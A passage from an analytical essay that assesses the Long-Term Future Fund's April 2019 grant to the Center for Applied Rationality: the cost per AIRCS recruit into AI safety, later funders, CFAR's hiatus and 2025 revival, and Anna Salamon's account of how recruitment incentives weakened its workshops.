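CFAR did not say what each AIRCS recruit had cost, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. Excluding the venue, it spent about $1.56 million in 2018 and, at its usual monthly rate, would have spent about $1.68 million in 2019. It gave about a third of its staff time to AIRCS. A third of the combined spending is about $1.08 million, or $120,000 for each of the nine people the workshops helped into safety work.

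The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Entries credited to AIRCS | Cost per entry |
|---|---|---|
| All nine count in full | 9 | about $120,000 |
| All nine count, and MIRI's debt of $215,000 to CFAR comes off the cost | 9 | about $96,000 |
| The three people who left were all among the nine, and do not count | 6 | about $180,000 |
| Each of the nine had a one in three chance of entering the field only because of AIRCS | 3 | about $360,000 |

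The last row is probably the most realistic, although its one-in-three figure is only a guess. A workshop adds nothing if the participant would have joined MIRI at the same time without it, and adds one year of work if they would have joined a year later.

MIRI provided staff for the workshops and reimbursed CFAR for some of the expense. Its payments reduced the cost of AIRCS to CFAR's donors, but not to AI safety funders as a whole, who were also supporting MIRI. The estimate also leaves out participants' time and any help the workshops gave to people who did not change jobs.

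If these figures are roughly right, AIRCS was a reasonable purchase for anyone who thought highly of MIRI's research. A good researcher may work in the field for many years, and MIRI got to know candidates before hiring them. CFAR said that its work had disproportionately helped MIRI, and that readers who thought little of MIRI's research should think less of CFAR too. Habryka trusted MIRI highly, so this did not deter him, and he later said he had heard particularly good things about AIRCS.

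The fund could also support aspiring researchers directly. In April 2019 it recommended several grants of $30,000 or less to individuals who wanted to study or do research on AI safety, so CFAR's $150,000 could have paid for five more at $30,000 each. Such grants cost less per person, but the applicants had already decided to work in the field, and assessing them took time that the fund's members did not have. AIRCS looked for people who had not yet made that decision and did some of the assessment itself.

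However, the grant was unrestricted, and only about a third of CFAR's effort went to AIRCS. If the grant was spent in the same proportion, it would have paid for $50,000 of AIRCS work, or about 0.4 of a recruit even on the generous count. Since Habryka expected MIRI to fund these workshops anyway, the grant's effect on recruitment could have been even smaller, unless the cuts it was meant to prevent would have left AIRCS without instructors. For the grant to have been worthwhile, most of its value had to come from CFAR's other work.

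Because Habryka cared most about epistemic norms, he expected most of the grant's value to come from them. CFAR's recruitment figures don't measure those norms. They count recruits, so the cost per recruit would be the same whether nine new researchers had learned excellent habits of thought or none.

CFAR guessed that effects other than career changes made up about half its impact, and cited the spread of the word "crux" as one sign of them. But the word could have spread without improving anyone's judgement. A better test would have been to ask applicants to forecast questions about AI with known closing dates, randomly assign some of them to a workshop, and compare the two groups' Brier scores a year later. This would have tested the skill CFAR named its strategy after, though not the philosophical arguments that Habryka considered hard to test by experiment.

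## What happened to CFAR afterwards, and how has the grant been judged?

Habryka published his next assessment of CFAR in early October 2019, in the fund's write-up of its August grant round. He had recommended another $150,000, twice the largest grant the fund paid in that round. Before CEA had finished its usual checks, a private donor offered CFAR the same amount, so the fund withdrew its recommendation. The Long-Term Future Fund's official record, *August 2019* (2019), lists CFAR separately from the 13 grants the fund paid, which totaled $415,697.

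### The promised review

In April, Habryka had expected to talk to most of CFAR's staff and then either ask for changes, stop funding CFAR, or become convinced by its plans. In his new write-up for the Long-Term Future Fund, he did none of these. He was still "relatively confused" about CFAR's long-term strategy, but recommended the money because he generally trusted CFAR to make good decisions.

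Habryka put much of his difficulty down to CFAR's choice not to be "legible", or easy for outsiders to understand and measure. He compared CFAR with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Donors can check that the nets have gone out and predict that the charity will buy more. If its staff could instead spend the money on whatever they thought best, donors would have to judge how well the staff think and what the charity's culture is like. Habryka believed funders had to judge CFAR this way.

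He saw some benefit in this, because organisations that depend on simple measures tend to choose work that looks good to donors, and job applicants learn to fake the qualities that such organisations reward. But he thought CFAR had gone too far, because evidence that convinces people with different views also helps an organisation find out whether its work has real effects.

Some of his reasons for trusting CFAR addressed doubts he had raised in April. He had first written then that Anna Salamon had stepped back, but he now expected her to keep making a large part of CFAR's strategic plans. He was also more optimistic about CFAR's access to talent because he was excited about several people in its new instructor training. CFAR's *May newsletter* had announced the training as its first in two years. His other reasons were that CFAR's culture had strong foundations and that he had made many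 of his own best strategic decisions at CFAR events or with their help. He admitted that other people would probably not find this evidence compelling.

Habryka did not return to his worries that the staff had lost interest in intro workshops and cared less than their predecessors about forming true beliefs. CFAR's application, which he quoted, partly addressed the first worry, since CFAR planned to run or co-run over 100 days of workshops in 2019, including the intro workshop. CFAR also described recruitment as probably its most important form of impact, while Habryka had cared most about norms.

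The fund therefore gained less from the review than expected in April, when Habryka wanted to wait so that he could work out where CFAR was heading. By the next round he still did not know. Apart from Salamon's role and the new trainees, he could have given most of his reasons in April.

He also didn't say how much the fund should give CFAR in future. The EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* entry puts CFAR's total from Effective Altruism Funds at "over $300,000" by June 2022. Beckstead's 2018 grant and the April 2019 grant add up to $324,021, so the April grant was probably the fund's last to CFAR before that date.

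### Other funders

The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* records two grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2019, $110,000 in August and $150,000 in November. SFF and the private donor together gave CFAR $410,000, almost three times the April grant.

Other funders were evidently willing to support CFAR, so one of them might have rescued it in the spring if the LTFF had not. However, the SFF made its first grants only in August, when CFAR still had a trained staff. Funders might have been less generous if CFAR had just laid off many of its people.

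CFAR's next winter appeal ran until 15 January 2020. Telleen-Lawton (2019) said in *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser* that donations were unusually valuable because CFAR did not know where its long-term funding would come from. The appeal raised $225,552, which was slightly above its $200,000 target, far below its $650,000 stretch goal, and only 30% of what CFAR had raised two winters earlier.

The weak result suggests that the appeal CFAR skipped in 2018 might not have raised much either. If it would have raised about $225,000, the LTFF's grant replaced two thirds of the loss. The rest of CFAR's shortage would then have come from donors giving less than before, which a bridging grant could not fix.

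Open Philanthropy had by then decided to stop its general support of CFAR. In February 2020 it made a final grant of $375,000, which it described as an "exit grant" providing about a year of operating support. At the rate CFAR planned to spend, the money would last a little over three months, so the description makes more sense if it refers to a year of Open Philanthropy's own contribution, cut by a quarter from the usual $500,000.

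Open Philanthropy did not explain on the grant's page why it was leaving. It had said in *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018) that it would judge the previous grant mainly by whether CFAR provided adequate evidence that its programmes improved people's careers. It may have found the evidence inadequate, but this is only a guess. In 2022 it still recommended $700,000 over two years for a summer programme for school students that was legally part of CFAR.

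### Why the workshops stopped

The pandemic made CFAR's residential workshops impractical. In June 2020 the instructor Adam Scholl announced that CFAR was on a sabbatical. The staff were reading, learning and considering options for what to do next, including online workshops and mentoring by video. By September CFAR was testing a coaching programme.

CFAR did so little in public over the next two years that people began to wonder whether it still existed. On 28 May 2022, the LessWrong user niplav pointed out in *What is Going On With CFAR?* (2022) that CFAR had not updated its website since December 2020. Salamon replied the next day that CFAR was "not defunct". She said she was at a small workshop with two colleagues and seven other people, most of them occasional CFAR instructors, and that CFAR now had four core staff, all part-time and paid by the hour.

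CFAR had also lost much of its reason to run AIRCS, the workshops for programmers. MIRI had sponsored them to find recruits for particular research programmes that it had since discontinued. Habryka was probably right in 2019 that MIRI would keep paying for AIRCS in the near future, but the workshops depended on MIRI's research plans as well as on CFAR's survival.

In autumn 2022 CFAR held four free experimental workshops in the Czech Republic, then no more mainline workshops until November 2025. The pandemic can explain why CFAR stopped in 2020, but not the three-year gap after it started again.

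Lack of money is not a very convincing explanation either. The EA Forum entry puts the SFF's total support for CFAR at over $1.6 million by June 2022, of which only $260,000 came in 2019. The rest, over $1.3 million, averages roughly $500,000 a year, about what Open Philanthropy used to give. Some of it may have been for LessWrong or other projects that were legally part of CFAR, but CFAR could still afford to offer its 2022 workshops for free.

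### Salamon's explanation

In *Comment reply* (June 2022), Salamon offered what she called "personal guesswork" about why CFAR had not got further in developing an art of rationality that helps people with hard problems such as AI risk.

Salamon's main point was that CFAR kept or dropped a class largely based on whether the instructors believed in it and whether students liked it and seemed to change, without testing carefully enough whether it helped anyone make progress on problems in the outside world. She had hoped that caring about AI safety would keep the work honest, but it usually takes years to find out whether a technique has helped. CFAR could see much sooner whether people were moving into AI-safety careers, or coming to trust MIRI and people she agreed with.

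Salamon's example was internal double crux, a technique she had developed in which people hold a conversation with themselves to bring their gut expectations into line with their abstract beliefs. CFAR put many participants through a 90-minute version about whether AI risk is real, and she gave it a prominent place in AIRCS partly because it often persuaded people to take the risk seriously. She later concluded that people had often used it to talk themselves into things they already had some motive to believe. One participant had burnt out doing AI-safety work. After a session with her, he was no longer very worried about the burnout and went back to the field, and about a year later he was badly burnt out again.

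She also regretted how she had behaved at AIRCS. MIRI could not discuss its private research, so she wanted participants to be impressed by its thinking. She therefore avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and often kept quiet when her own views went against MIRI's and were likely to be wrong.

This matters for the April grant because Habryka had hoped AIRCS would focus almost entirely on helping people form true beliefs, and according to Salamon, the need to recruit people was making the workshops worse at that. Her account also supports the lawyer who objected to CFAR's new focus in 2016, fearing that staff would favour methods that led people to worry about AI. Salamon had tried to prevent this by teaching people to think rather than persuading them, but she believed the incentives had affected her choices anyway.

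Several readers thought CFAR had done better than the post suggested, and one wrote that it had got "quite far". Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, agreed that it had done some real good. She said it had introduced people who went on to work together, run workshops that left many participants more reflective for a time, and taught several useful techniques, including double crux. She also guessed that it had helped effective altruists keep caring about true beliefs as many newcomers joined them, which is close to the benefit Habryka valued most, but she wasn't sure whether CFAR's effect there had been good or bad.

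In the comments on *Comment reply*, one person familiar with CFAR's work knew of no sustained attempt by CFAR to develop standardised tests of rationality. Another reader avoided the workshops as "far too culty" but found many useful techniques in the handbook and still used some of them. This is only one case, but it suggests that people could get some of CFAR's benefits without attending a workshop.

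### CFAR in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 CFAR announced two pilot workshops after what Salamon called "about five years of hibernation". CFAR's *November 2025 workshop pilot program* confirms that the first pilot, in California that November, was the organisation's first mainline workshop since 2022. About two thirds of the material came from the old workshops. The fee ranged from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, compared with $3,900 before 2020. CFAR now calls itself "A Center for Applied Rationality", because it no longer wants to seem like the one official centre for the subject.

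CFAR's purpose has changed more than its teaching. In CFAR's fundraising post at the end of 2025, Salamon wrote that the organization's work was no longer designed to recruit people into AI safety or influence AI policy. Most of its donations from 2012 to 2020 had come from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or might help in some other way. She would now rather close CFAR than go back to raising money on that basis.

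Salamon said she could no longer run the old workshops herself. She had paid most attention to participants who might work on AI safety, donate, or spread the community's ideas, and thought the instructors had claimed more authority than they deserved. Many of the old staff worked more than 60 hours a week, and many instructors had a very hard time. This fits the former instructor's view in 2019 that most people had left because of burnout. The new instructors are all part-time, partly to avoid the same problems.

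CFAR is also much smaller. At the end of 2025 it had about $129,000, enough for four months, so it was spending a little over $30,000 a month, less than a quarter of its 2019 rate. The November workshop had lost about $28,400. CFAR still owned its Bodega Bay venue, and Salamon thought selling it would pay for a few years of work at the current budget.

In the comments on the September announcement, Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR until 2019 and wrote its handbook, warned people not to attend the workshops. He said that some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first and that he did not trust them to do so now, though he thought more than 95% of participants had not had this problem. He chose not to give details, so outsiders cannot easily assess his warning. Salamon mentioned his objection in the fundraising post and noted that two other former instructors had welcomed the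 workshops' return.

According to CFAR's home page, participants give an average score of 9.2 out of 10 when asked whether they are glad they came. This is good evidence that people enjoyed the workshops, but Salamon thought CFAR had relied too much on this kind of feedback.

CFAR planned about four mainline workshops for 2026. It held one near Austin, Texas, in January. In June, CFAR (2026) announced another in the San Francisco Bay Area for 30 September to 4 October.

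### Judging the April grant

In his write-up of the August 2019 round, Habryka estimated, very roughly, that it was 25% less cost-effective than the April round, and he stood by his April reasons for supporting CFAR. But he had recommended many of the grants in both rounds, only about six months had passed, and he was comparing whole rounds rather than rating the CFAR grant.

Most of the later criticism and praise concerns CFAR as an organisation, so someone can agree with all of Salamon's criticisms and still think the fund was right to give CFAR a few more months in April 2019. As far as its accounts show, CFAR avoided the drastic cuts that the grant was meant to prevent. Excluding the venue, it spent slightly more per month in 2019 than in 2018. It is much less clear whether CFAR would have managed this without the LTFF's money.

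Later events limit how much value the grant could have saved. CFAR announced its sabbatical about 14 months after the grant, and at its 2019 rate it would have spent about $2 million in that time. If its work was worth what it cost, even closing CFAR in April 2019 would have destroyed at most about $2 million of value before the pandemic stopped the workshops anyway. That is more than the $600,000 needed for the bridging argument to hold on favourable assumptions, but less than the $3 million needed if the grant had only a one in ten chance of preventing the cuts. The estimate would be higher if, as Habryka thought, CFAR's work was worth more than it cost, and lower if it counted the good that funders could have done elsewhere with the money CFAR no longer needed.

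Several of Habryka's April worries proved justified, though not always for the reasons he gave. He feared that CFAR would care less about truth-seeking because its early staff had left. Salamon also thought the spirit of rationality had been weaker at CFAR in 2018 than in the wider community ten years earlier, but she was one of the early staff herself and blamed the pressure to recruit and impress people. Habryka also feared that the staff no longer wanted to run intro workshops, and by 2022 Salamon was not sure she would run anything like them again.

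In his second write-up, Habryka had listed Salamon's influence over CFAR's strategy as a reason to trust its future decisions. In 2020 she changed her mind about what kinds of organisation could do any good, and she later said she hesitated to run workshops mainly because she doubted whether CFAR could stop treating participants as people to be influenced. The pandemic closed the workshops, but her doubts probably did more to keep them closed after 2022.
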